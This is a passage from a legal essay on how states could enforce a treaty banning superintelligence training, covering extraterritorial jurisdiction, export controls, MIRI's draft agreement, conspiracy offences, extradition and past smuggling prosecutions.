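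This ground for jurisdiction suits a ban on superintelligence best. The British and American bills already define superintelligence at least partly by the danger it poses to the state, so a legislature could fairly easily present the ban as a security law.

The main difficulty is that the act must usually be "directed against" the state, in the wording of the 1987 Restatement. Unlike a man who forges pounds, and so picks Britain's currency, the Abu Dhabi company has not picked any country. One could reply that the forger may not wish Britain any harm either, and that the danger he creates is what matters. This reply is fairly good for a training run far larger than any tried so far.

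Britain could hardly claim that a foreign company threatened its survival by training a model just over MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Anyone can download these models, and British students already use them.

Governments can also abuse this ground for jurisdiction. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 applies to foreigners abroad, and weeks after it took effect, Chinese state media reported that the police wanted Samuel Chu, an American citizen living in the United States who had been lobbying his own government. Countries that condemned Hong Kong's claim of jurisdiction would want a much narrower one for AI.

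The illustrative article on criminal offences could therefore permit such prosecutions without requiring them:

> A party may apply these offences to the acts of foreigners in a state outside this treaty if the training run is larger than any completed before the treaty came into force. The party shall first give the suspect's own state an opportunity to prosecute.

Higgins and colleagues proposed the second sentence's safeguard for universal jurisdiction, which lets states punish certain crimes no matter who commits them or where. The Emirates would not have to accept this paragraph, but the parties could not complain when another party used it, and repeated use might eventually help create a new customary ground for jurisdiction.

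### When an American ban applies abroad

American judges would begin with their own statute and presume that it does not apply abroad. Ryngaert explains that they presume this even when applying the statute abroad would not conflict with foreign law.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they had bought outside the United States. The alleged fraud began at the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim because the securities law they relied on covered only shares listed on American exchanges or bought in the United States.

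*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out two steps for deciding whether an American statute covers a case involving foreign conduct. A court first looks for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If there is none, it asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. The European Community had accused the tobacco company of helping drug traffickers launder money. The Court held that the American racketeering law could reach some foreign conduct, because Congress had clearly extended several of the underlying crimes abroad. But a private plaintiff also had to prove an injury in the United States, and the Community had given up its claims for any such injury.

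Like an American working abroad, the Abu Dhabi company would probably fall outside a ban that did not mention foreign conduct. Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but the Supreme Court has held that general words like "any" do not overcome the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States. Their summary also sets a policy of preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, through agreements and measures such as export controls, but a court would probably read that as an instruction to diplomats rather than an extension of the ban to foreign conduct.

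Congress could solve this with one sentence. The law against giving material support to foreign terrorist groups, for example, states that "there is extraterritorial Federal jurisdiction over an offense under this section". American courts would have to apply a ban with similar wording even if it violated international law, because a clear federal statute prevails in those courts. The Emirates could still protest that the United States had broken its obligations to them.

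### A charge without an arrest

A valid law would not let British or American police enter the laboratory. Under the *Lotus* judgment, even at sea, a government would break international law if its warship sent an officer aboard a foreign vessel to take evidence after a collision. Higgins and colleagues likewise considered the ban on policing foreign territory the one firm prohibition.

A charge can still restrict where people travel. Higgins and colleagues compared circulating an arrest warrant to locking radar onto an aircraft, because the suspect knows that somebody may act on the warrant at any time. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. The threat of arrest would probably matter more to a chief executive who needed to meet investors in London, but she would have little need to go there if the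 Emirati government paid for the project.

### Chips, customers and subsidiaries

A government can forbid its own companies to supply a foreign laboratory even if it has no jurisdiction over that laboratory. The Abu Dhabi run would be hard to carry out without foreign suppliers. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 117,000 H100 chips, even if they all ran at full capacity. The chips would cost roughly $3.7 billion at 2025 prices. The Emirates could easily afford that, but nobody could buy that many chips without the manufacturers noticing.

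A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. American export law extends to some goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the United States used this power to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Since October 2022 it has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them.

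Export controls do not affect chips that a country already has, so a treaty that took five years to negotiate would give the Emirates five years to stock up. The controls also cost the exporting country money. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales.

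Senator Sanders has proposed restricting exports to change other countries' laws. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain protections. Section 4 would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training or use of AI, to any country without comparable laws. The bill remains a proposal.

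The idea is promising, but the bill's conditions go far beyond safety. Congress would have to pass laws that require government review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing jobs to AI, keep data centres from raising electricity bills, and ensure that data centre construction creates union jobs. A country that imprisoned people for unlicensed training might still be ineligible for chips because it subsidised a data centre. The export ban would also begin at once, before the United States had the laws it expected of other countries. A treaty should have a simpler test, allowing chip exports only to countries that punish training above the limit and admit inspectors.

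Access to rich markets is another source of leverage. Ryngaert describes how the European Union makes foreign companies follow its data protection rules if they want European customers. The EU's AI Act similarly covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Poorer countries may feel that richer countries are using such rules to impose their values, though Ryngaert finds fewer protests than one might expect. This leverage would work well against a company that needs customers soon, but much less well against a laboratory that planned to keep its model to itself until it had built a superintelligence.

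If the Abu Dhabi company had a subsidiary in London, Britain could regulate the subsidiary like any other British company and seize its assets if it helped with the run. The United States put similar pressure on a foreign parent in 2024, when Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores there. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. A president could also postpone enforcement against an AI laboratory if he wanted to please its government.

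Banks give the United States leverage even over companies with no office there. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, largely because it had moved dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Ryngaert questions whether moving dollars this way creates a genuine connection to the United States. But few banks would risk their access to dollars to contest American jurisdiction, so the threat of losing that access could make it difficult for the Abu Dhabi company to pay its suppliers.

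### MIRI's answer to holdouts

Article I of MIRI's agreement requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures against superintelligence work in non-party states. It also allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Joining would therefore give the United Arab Emirates access to such chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members peaceful nuclear technology.

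Under Article XV, a state leaving the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, so leaving would not restore the freedom it had before joining.

Article XII authorizes "Protective Actions" against any state or company, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the parties must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the parties must publicly state its targets and the conditions for ending it. They may not use it to annex territory or change a government.

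Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the agreement's governing council reviews each action. Article XII of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also requires the council to report to a conference of all the parties.

The article relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think it also covers an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack and the company is not planning one. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would produce weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter. The case for striking Iraq was stronger in one respect, because the effects of a nuclear weapon were known.

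Even scholars who defend using force before a threat is imminent acknowledge that this is controversial. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard argue for letting AI systems authorize such force against grave threats, and call their own position "highly provocative".

The agreement cannot make a strike on the Emirates lawful. Its parties can promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they cannot waive the Emirates' right not to be attacked. The UN Charter also prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. A strike would be lawful if the Security Council approved it, but any permanent member could veto that approval.

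Scher and colleagues reply that this deterrent is essential to the agreement, and that stating it openly makes the consequences clear and lets the text limit abuse. They cite the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Only the sanctions clearly had the Security Council's authority. The other cases are evidence that states sometimes resort to cyberattacks and bombing, but they don't establish that states are allowed to do so.

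A better legal argument concerns timing. In 2017 Britain's attorney general said that a state judging whether an attack is imminent may consider whether it will have another opportunity to act. If a superintelligence could defeat every army, the last opportunity to stop it would come before it was finished. This would answer the objection that a strike came too early, but a lawyer would still have to explain why losing control of a commercial product counts as an armed attack.

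MIRI's supporters hope that nobody will have to carry out the threat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would not want to challenge a coalition including the United States, China and Russia. That is plausible for the Emirates if the coalition is united, but much less so for a holdout with nuclear weapons, because bombing its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

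The greatest danger may be a strike based on mistaken evidence. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons that did not exist. A data centre that forecasts the weather can look much like one that trains a forbidden model, and under Article XII the council might not review a strike until after it happened. MIRI's agreement gives parties 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Article XII should require the coalition to offer a non-party the same inspection before any strike, so that a government that is not training a forbidden model could prove it.

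## Projects and conspiracies divided among several states

A company could divide a forbidden project among several countries, so that no single government sees all of it. In their notes to Article VIII of MIRI's agreement, Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Suppose the company is in San Francisco, the employee is an engineer in London, and the chips are in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Assume for now that all three countries have joined the treaty.

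Something similar has already happened, apparently without breaking any law. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They copied the data on the drives to rented servers with Nvidia chips and used the servers to build an AI model. American export rules kept the most advanced chips out of China, but generally did not stop Chinese companies from using them elsewhere.

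If each country banned only complete training runs on its own territory, everyone in the three-state case would have an excuse. The company trained nothing in America, the engineer owned no chips, and the data centre just rented out machines. A treaty can address this by making each contribution a crime, punishing the plan that connects them, or doing both.

### Making each kind of help a crime

Article VIII(4) of MIRI's agreement covers the separate contributions. It forbids parties to help with banned research, encourage it or pass it on. The list of examples includes paying for the work or commissioning it, overseeing it, and letting it run on one's machines. It also covers supplying restricted chips or software, bringing researchers together, and spreading the methods through lessons or papers. Scher and colleagues varied the list so that each state would be responsible for stopping the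 activities on its own territory, wherever the rest of the project was. The United States would have to stop the company from funding and supervising the work, Britain would have to stop the engineer from doing it, and the Emirates would have to stop the data centre from hosting it.

This would make a prosecutor's job much easier. In Abu Dhabi, she would have to prove that the data centre's manager supplied the chips and knew what they were for, but not who thought of the project or what the board in San Francisco intended. Her case could go ahead even if the American one collapsed.

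A prosecutor must prove what a helper, such as a manager, knew. Dividing a project among several states therefore still protects helpers whom the organizers have kept ignorant, but it does little to protect the organizers.

The paragraph is addressed to "Parties", so a government could read it as a promise not to fund banned research itself, with no duty to stop a private bank from funding it. Only the notes make clear that states should prohibit each activity. The paragraph also leaves out oversized training runs, as does the duty to penalize in Article IX. The illustrative article on criminal offences avoids both problems.

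A company could also divide the computing. If three data centres in three countries each did 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of the work on one model, none would reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, but the total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI would restrict research on training methods that make this easier. The criminal law should also count the work as one run, which the illustrative article could do by adding:

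> Computing done in several places, at home or abroad, to train one model counts as a single run.

### Punishing the plan

Offences of helping with a crime are less useful when little has been done towards it. A paper from UNAFEI, a UN institute in Japan that trains criminal justice officials, describes a plan to smuggle drugs into Japan. The organizer has contacted two accomplices, but nobody has bought any drugs. Under many countries' laws this is not yet an attempt, so the police could not arrest anyone. If they wait, the smugglers may complete the crime and escape across a border.

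Common-law countries deal with this through the crime of conspiracy. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences* explains that under English law the agreement is itself the criminal act, even if nobody carries it out. Negotiating without reaching an agreement is not enough. Someone who agrees and then changes her mind is still guilty, though a judge may reduce her sentence.

The main American conspiracy statute also requires an overt act, which is something at least one conspirator does to advance the plan, even if it is legal. Suppose the engineer agrees on Monday to carry out an illegal run, tells the company on Tuesday that she is out, and the company pays a deposit for the chips on Wednesday. Under English law she committed conspiracy on Monday, but under the American statute she probably did not commit it at all, because she withdrew before anyone acted.

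A conspiracy charge gives prosecutors two advantages. According to the CPS, they can use what one conspirator wrote or did to further the plan as evidence against the others, provided there is also evidence that the conspiracy existed and that both people were in it. An email from San Francisco about the size of the run could therefore help convict the engineer. The maximum sentence is also generally the same as for the planned crime, so under the British superintelligence bill two people could face life imprisonment for an agreement they never carried out. That is a good reason to limit the offence to people who knew what they were agreeing to. English law largely does this already, because conspirators would have to know or intend that the run would exceed the limit, even if recklessness about its size were enough for the main offence.

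Most civil-law countries instead punish participation in a criminal group. *Criminal association* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, traces this offence to the French criminal code of 1810. Prosecutors must show that the accused intentionally took part in the group and knew at least its general aims, but they do not have to identify a moment of agreement. If the accused's own work was lawful, such as bookkeeping, she must also have known that it would help the group commit crimes.

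This suits a company fairly well, because employees often join a project that others planned long before. But it could be harsh on a laboratory with thousands of staff, most of whom work on lawful products. The knowledge requirement would protect a cook who didn't know about the illegal run, but an accountant who knew about it and paid for the chips could be convicted.

### The choice in Article 5

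The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime of 2000 lets states choose between these approaches. In *Is the UNTOC working* (2024), a report by the organized crime research network GI-TOC, people who took part in the negotiations recall some resistance at first. Countries still adopted the convention by consensus, and nearly all have since joined.

Article 5 of the *United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime* requires each state to create one or both of two offences. The first is agreeing with at least one other person to commit a serious crime for material gain. A state may limit this offence to agreements that someone acts on or that involve an organized criminal group. The second is taking an active part in a criminal group's activities while knowing its aims. Whichever a state chooses, it must also punish people who organize, direct or assist a serious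 crime involving such a group. UNODC's *Definitions in the Organized Crime Convention* explains that the negotiators treated the two approaches as equivalent.

A superintelligence treaty should copy Article 5 of the organized crime convention, which requires a state that does not make conspiracy a crime to punish participation in an organized criminal group instead. Every state that joins must therefore punish group planning in some form. The illustrative article, like the 1988 drug trafficking convention, asks states to punish conspiracy only as far as their constitutions allow.

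### Who may prosecute

Article 15 of the convention (United Nations, 2000) requires each state to have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, on ships flying its flag and on aircraft registered there. It allows, but does not require, a state to prosecute when the offender or the victim is its national, or when people conspire abroad to commit a serious crime on its territory. If a state refuses to extradite someone solely because she is its national, it must be able to try her itself.

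In the three-state case, each government could probably claim that part of the offence took place on its territory. The convention does not rank these claims. It only requires governments that learn of parallel investigations to consult one another "as appropriate". For an AI project, it would usually make sense for the Emirates to stop the chips and preserve the logs first. The United States could then try the managers, since most of the witnesses and company records would be there.

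The convention could help them work together. States must give each other "the widest measure of mutual legal assistance", including searches, business records and expert evaluations. As far as their legal systems permit, they must also be able to confiscate equipment used in or intended for an offence, and another state can ask them to do so. An American request could therefore lead an Emirati court to confiscate the chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no provisions this specific.

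### Would the organized crime convention already apply?

It would not apply to superintelligence work today, because no country has made that work a crime. If one of the current bills passed, whether it applied would depend mainly on the project's size and purpose.

The convention covers any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years, so it can apply to crimes that nobody had thought of in 2000. The British bill's life sentence and the American bill's 20 years are far above this threshold, as is the maximum of at least ten years that the illustrative article requires. If a state implemented MIRI's agreement with fines alone, the offence would not qualify, however large the fines. Negotiators who chose administrative penalties would therefore also lose the convention's help with investigations.

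The crime must also involve an organized criminal group of three or more people, which has existed for some time and aims to commit a serious crime. Only people in a company who share the criminal aim count toward the three. If one manager and one engineer planned the run and deceived everyone else, there would be only two. Large projects would usually pass this test, since they need people to approve the money, write the code and run the chips.

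The group must seek "a financial or other material benefit". A company that hopes to sell its model easily meets this condition, even if its founders also have charitable aims. A volunteer group that planned to give its model away might not meet it, and nor might a defence ministry that wanted a military advantage. The negotiators included the condition largely to keep groups with purely political aims out of a treaty about organized crime. The condition makes little sense for superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous if its builders expected no profit.

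The cross-border condition is the easiest to meet. An offence qualifies if it is committed in more than one state, if a substantial part of the planning or control takes place in another state, or if it has substantial effects in another state. The three-state case meets at least the first two of these alternatives.

Prosecutors would not have to prove all of these conditions to a jury. The UN's *Legislative Guide* says that states must not make the cross-border element part of the crime in their own law, and that they may require a criminal group only where Article 5 does. The conditions mainly determine when governments must help each other. The convention would therefore be a useful supplement to a superintelligence treaty for commercial projects, but the treaty should have its own rules on cooperation, with no condition about money.

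### Where a conspiracy takes place

In October 1924, during Prohibition, an American coast guard ship stopped the *Quadra*, a British steamer loaded with liquor, off San Francisco. A treaty with Britain allowed such seizures within an hour's sail of the coast. The steamer's captain, Ford, and his officers had stayed at sea while their partners on shore gave instructions and small boats carried the liquor in. The evidence included 83 dollar bills cut in half, with liquor orders written on them. Prosecutors thought the smugglers used the bills to identify one another's agents.

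Ford argued that he could not have broken American law from outside the country. Chief Justice William Taft rejected this argument in the US Supreme Court's *Ford et al. v. United States* (1927) and upheld the convictions. The conspirators on the ship had been in constant contact with those in San Francisco, some of the overt acts took place in the United States, and the aim was to commit a crime there. The prosecutors had also accused the men of violating the treaty with Britain, but Taft ignored that part of the charge because the treaty did not create any offence.

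The London engineer's position is much like Captain Ford's. She may never have visited America, but she is carrying out a plan with people in San Francisco who act on it there. An American court could probably try her if the police caught her. But Ford's liquor was going to California, while her model is in Abu Dhabi. The American statute should therefore make it a crime in the United States to direct or finance a foreign run, so that the plan clearly involves a crime there.

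Ford's partners had already landed liquor, but the Privy Council's *Somchai Liangsiriprasert v. The Government of the United States of America* (1990) dealt with a plan that nobody had yet begun to carry out in the target country. Liangsiriprasert, a Thai man accused of plotting to send heroin to the United States, went to Hong Kong to collect payment. He did not know that he was dealing with an undercover American agent, and the police arrested him. To decide on his extradition, the judges had to consider whether Hong Kong could try people who had conspired abroad to traffic drugs in Hong Kong but had not yet done anything there.

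Lord Griffiths found nothing in "precedent, comity or good sense" to stop an English court from trying people who conspire abroad to commit a crime in England, even if nobody has yet acted on the plan there. Comity is the respect that states show for one another's authority. In *Regina v Sansom*, English judges confirmed that the same rule applied to conspiracies under English statute. If managers in San Francisco agreed that an engineer would break English law in London, an English court could therefore try them before the engineer had done anything, although the police would have to wait until the managers came to England to arrest them.

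English courts have since gone further. In the Court of Appeal case *Piotr Laskowski v R* (2023), a man in the Netherlands used an encrypted phone to offer five kilograms of cocaine to a man in England. The judges held that he made the offer in the Netherlands, but they saw no reason why an English court could not try him. A drug passes through many hands before it reaches its users, and the law would fail in its purpose if English courts lost jurisdiction over one stage of that chain. The same reasoning would suit an AI project whose money, code and chips come from different countries.

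These cases concern plots aimed at the country that prosecutes. For a long time, English courts could not try most plots aimed at other countries. In *Board of Trade v Owen* (1957), men in London had plotted to obtain West German export licences for metals by lying about where the metals would go. The House of Lords held that a conspiracy in England to commit a crime abroad was generally not an English crime.

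Parliament reversed that rule in 1998 by adding section 1A to the *Criminal Law Act 1977*. A conspiracy to do something abroad is now a crime in England and Wales if it meets four conditions:

- the plan involves an act or event in another country
- that act or event is a crime there
- the plan would be an ordinary English conspiracy if English courts could try the planned offence
- someone joined the plan in England, or did something there in connection with it

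The section treats a message sent or received in England as an act done there, and it applies to people whatever their nationality. The court assumes the second condition is met unless the defence challenges it in time. The CPS says prosecutors also need the Attorney General's consent.

Prosecutors might not need section 1A to charge the London engineer, because designing and controlling the run from London could itself be an offence in England. The section would matter more if she did only a small part of the work, such as restarting the program when it crashed. Her emails would satisfy the fourth condition, and the run in Abu Dhabi would satisfy the first two if the Emirates had banned it. The third is less certain because clause 38 of the British superintelligence bill makes location part of the definition of the offence. Her lawyer could therefore argue that a run abroad would be no offence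 at all, rather than an offence that English courts cannot try. Parliament should remove that doubt in the bill.

Section 1A also exempts people acting on behalf of the Crown. A British official who conspired with a foreign military laboratory could not be charged under it, even though the illustrative article requires states to punish public officials.

### If one country stays out

If the Emirates had not joined the treaty and the run were legal there, American and British prosecutors could still charge the managers and the engineer for what they did at home. But the second condition of section 1A would not be met for the run itself, and Emirati police would have no reason to stop it.

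Prosecutors might avoid the problem with section 1A by relying on a different foreign act. If American law made it a crime to finance an illegal run, the company's payments from San Francisco would be an offence in the country where they were made. An English court could then treat the engineer's agreement as a conspiracy to commit that offence, provided financing was also a separate crime in English law. This is a strong argument for listing each kind of help separately, as Article VIII(4) does.

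The Emirates belong to the organized crime convention, but the convention would not add much. It lets a state refuse legal assistance if the conduct is not a crime under that state's own law. The state may still choose to help, but a government that wanted the project would not do so.

| State outside the treaty | What the other two can still do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | Charge the engineer, stop the chips | The managers and most of the money |
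| The engineer's | Charge the managers, stop the chips | The engineer, unless she travels |
| The data centre's | Charge the managers and the engineer | The chips and the logs |

It would be worst for the data centre's country to stay out of the treaty, because the centre's operators could replace an arrested engineer with somebody local and finish the run. If only the company's country stayed out, the chips would still be in a treaty state. Scher and colleagues would let customers from non-parties rent such chips under monitoring, but they suggest that the parties could ban this if necessary. Banning large rentals to non-parties from the start seems wise, because inspectors cannot question managers in a country that has not joined.

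### The trials of A.Q. Khan's network

Khan's network is the best-known case of a forbidden project divided among countries. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya's centrifuge programme, a South African company built the piping, Swiss engineers supplied expertise, and traders in Dubai arranged shipments. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German ship carrying some of the parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, so the network had largely collapsed before most of the trials began.

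| Country | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A.Q. Khan | Four years in his absence in 1983 for attempted espionage, overturned because he had not properly received the summons |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos, a supplier | One year in 2005, with eight months suspended |
| Pakistan | A.Q. Khan | Pardon in 2004, then confinement to his home until 2009 |
| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir, who handled much of the network's business | Detention without trial from 2004 to 2008, no charges |
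| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, engineers | Suspended sentences of 18 and 13 years in 2007 and 2008 |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, an engineer | Five and a half years in 2008, after a first trial collapsed |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco | Sentences of up to 50 months in 2012, with no further time in prison |

No public record suggests that Dubai, where much of the trading took place, prosecuted any of the main figures.

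South African prosecutors had the best evidence. Police had found eleven shipping containers of equipment, and the man whose company built it testified in return for having the charges dropped. In Malaysia, police accepted that people at the factory did not know what its parts were for. A centrifuge part can look like a part for an oil pump, and the purpose of training code is even harder to recognize. Inside witnesses are therefore likely to be even more important in AI cases, and MIRI's agreement would help by offering whistleblowers protection and asylum.

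The Swiss case ended in a plea deal nearly nine years after the seizure of the ship. Urs Tinner said he had been working for the CIA, and the United States left Swiss requests for legal assistance unanswered for about a year. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of many of the files, which included nuclear weapon designs, because it feared they might leak.

Prosecutors in an AI case could face the same dilemma, since the best evidence might be the model itself or a dangerous new training method. Defence lawyers would have a right to examine it, but every copy would be a risk. A treaty should let the technical body keep such evidence in a secure place where experts for both sides can test it.

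The greatest failure of cooperation was Pakistan's refusal to let foreign investigators question Khan, whom many Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. The founder of a leading AI company might receive similar protection at home, particularly if ministers had quietly encouraged the project.

### Smuggled AI chips

American prosecutors have moved much faster against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China. These cases often resemble the three-state case, with sellers in the United States, intermediaries in South-East Asia and customers in China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping advanced Nvidia chips without licences, using companies in Singapore and Malaysia. That November they charged four people in Florida with conspiring to send chips to China, some through a Tampa company that claimed to deal in real estate.

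In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors accused other men of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. On the day of the department's announcement, President Trump said he would allow some H200 sales to China. Hsu was still guilty because he had no licence, but a president who is relaxing a rule makes it harder to persuade judges and foreign governments that breaking it is a serious crime.

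The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro and two other men. According to the indictment, a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the men helped divert many of them to China. They allegedly set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. An AI treaty's inspectors would need to test the chips they count, because dummy servers could pass a visual check.

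Prosecutors in these cases have relied mostly on missing licences, false shipping papers and payments. They do not have to prove what the Chinese customers did with the chips. This supports defining the AI offence by the size of a training run and the lack of permission.

Cooperation has been patchier. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. Singapore does not enforce American export rules as its own law, but lying to a supplier is a crime there. Prosecutors could use the same approach against a company that deceived a foreign data centre about an AI project, even in a country with no AI offence. American courts mostly cannot reach the customers in China, so mainly sellers and middlemen will go to prison.

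Even these fairly quick investigations would be too slow to stop a training run. In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly got 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China by January 2025, about ten months before prosecutors announced the charges. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Together, the 400 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 93 days at full capacity, or about 230 days at a more realistic 40 per cent. The customers therefore had time to train a model up to MIRI's limit before anyone was charged.

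## Extradition, official immunity and an international crime

The FBI could arrest Virgil Griffith because he flew to Los Angeles. If a suspect stays abroad, prosecutors normally need another government to hand her over. Extradition usually happens under a treaty between the two countries. The prosecutors' country sends a request describing the alleged crime, and police in the other country arrest the suspect. A judge there checks that the request meets the treaty's conditions, and a minister often makes the final decision. The suspect can appeal along the way, so a contested case may take years.

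### Double criminality

Double criminality is the rule that a suspect can be extradited only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. It keeps a government from having to help punish something its own law allows. Judges generally look at what the suspect did and disregard what each country calls the offence.

Ian Norris, the former head of the British company Morgan Crucible, benefited from this rule. American prosecutors accused him of fixing the prices of carbon products. Price-fixing had long been a crime in the United States, but Britain created a specific offence only in 2003, after the alleged scheme had ended. In 2008 the House of Lords held that Britain could not extradite him on that charge. Britain did extradite him in 2010 on charges of obstructing the American investigation, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. An AI executive who destroyed training logs might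 also be extraditable for obstruction, even from a country with no AI offence.

The date in the Norris case matters most for a superintelligence treaty. If one party lowered its limit on training in March and another did not do so until the following year, the second could not extradite anyone for a training run that took place in between and stayed below its old limit.

Extradition can also fail because the two countries require different states of mind for the offence. Suppose Canada punishes recklessness about the size of a run and Germany punishes only intent. The founder of the Toronto start-up exceeds the limit and moves to Berlin. If she wrote an email calculating that the run would exceed the limit, Germany can extradite her. If her engineers only warned her that it might, Germany could still extradite her if she accepted that outcome, because German law treats someone who foresees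 a result and accepts it as acting intentionally. But if she sincerely trusted that the run would finish before reaching the limit, she was only negligent under German law, and Germany would have to refuse.

Even a successful request could leave Canada with a weaker case. Under the rule of speciality, a state may usually try an extradited person only for the offences for which the other state agreed to extradite them. So if the email turned out to be ambiguous, Canadian prosecutors might not be able to rely on recklessness instead.

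The British superintelligence bill sets no limit on computation, so it would not match a law that limits the size of training runs. If the founder had fled to London after training a harmless but oversized translation model, she might have committed no crime under British law. The bill's life sentence could also obstruct Britain's own extradition requests. Portugal's constitution, for example, forbids extradition to face life imprisonment unless the requesting state guarantees that its courts will not impose or enforce that sentence.

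Double criminality can also depend on where the conduct took place. In *El-Khouri* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to send a London trader to the United States on insider dealing charges, because the conduct had taken place outside America and English law would not have covered the same case with the countries reversed. Clause 38 of the superintelligence bill, which exempts work done wholly abroad, could produce the same result. Suppose an American breaks an American law that covers nationals abroad by training a forbidden model in a country outside the treaty, and then settles in London. An English judge would probably have to release her.

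### Extradite or prosecute

China and Russia never extradite their own citizens, even to countries with similar laws, and Germany's constitution allows it only to other EU countries and international courts. The United States and Britain do extradite their citizens, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China and generally cannot extradite anyone without one. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a superintelligence treaty, would therefore hardly ever extradite suspects to each other.

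Suppression treaties require a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite him or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. The leading judgment on this duty to extradite or prosecute concerns Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then fled to Senegal. A Chadian commission blamed his government for about 40,000 deaths.

Habré's victims filed a complaint in Dakar in 2000. Senegal had joined the UN Convention against Torture more than a decade earlier, but it had never given its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by foreigners, so the courts dismissed the case. Belgium issued a warrant in 2005 and asked Senegal to extradite him. The International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal* reports that the appeal court in Dakar held that he had immunity as a former head of state.

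Belgium sued Senegal in 2009 and won. The International Court of Justice explained in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012) that extradition is an option, while submitting the case to prosecutors is an obligation that arises even if nobody has requested extradition. Belgium did not have to show that any victim was Belgian, because every party to the convention has an interest in compliance with it. Senegal could not excuse itself by citing the cost of a trial, and the court ordered it to act "without further delay".

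A special court in Dakar sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016. Senegal could have tried him in 2000 if it had passed the necessary law when it joined the convention. The delay clearly shows why a duty to legislate needs a deadline. For AI, the more urgent duty is to arrest the suspect and secure the chips before the training run finishes.

### Several claims to one suspect

International law has no general rule about which country goes first when several want to try the same person. In practice, the country holding the suspect has most of the power to decide. Under their guidelines, European prosecutors consider where most of the crime took place and where the evidence and witnesses are. NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces is stricter because it ranks the claims. A soldier's own country has the first right to try him for offences committed on duty, and the host country has it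 for most other offences.

A fixed ranking of jurisdictions would be awkward for an AI project divided among countries, because the best place for a trial depends on who kept the records and who will testify. A treaty could instead let the country holding the suspect prosecute first unless the others agreed on a better place within, say, 60 days.

Whether a second country may retry someone depends on where she is. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids trying someone twice for the same offence, but the UN committee that monitors it reads this as applying only within one country. Most European countries also respect one another's final verdicts.

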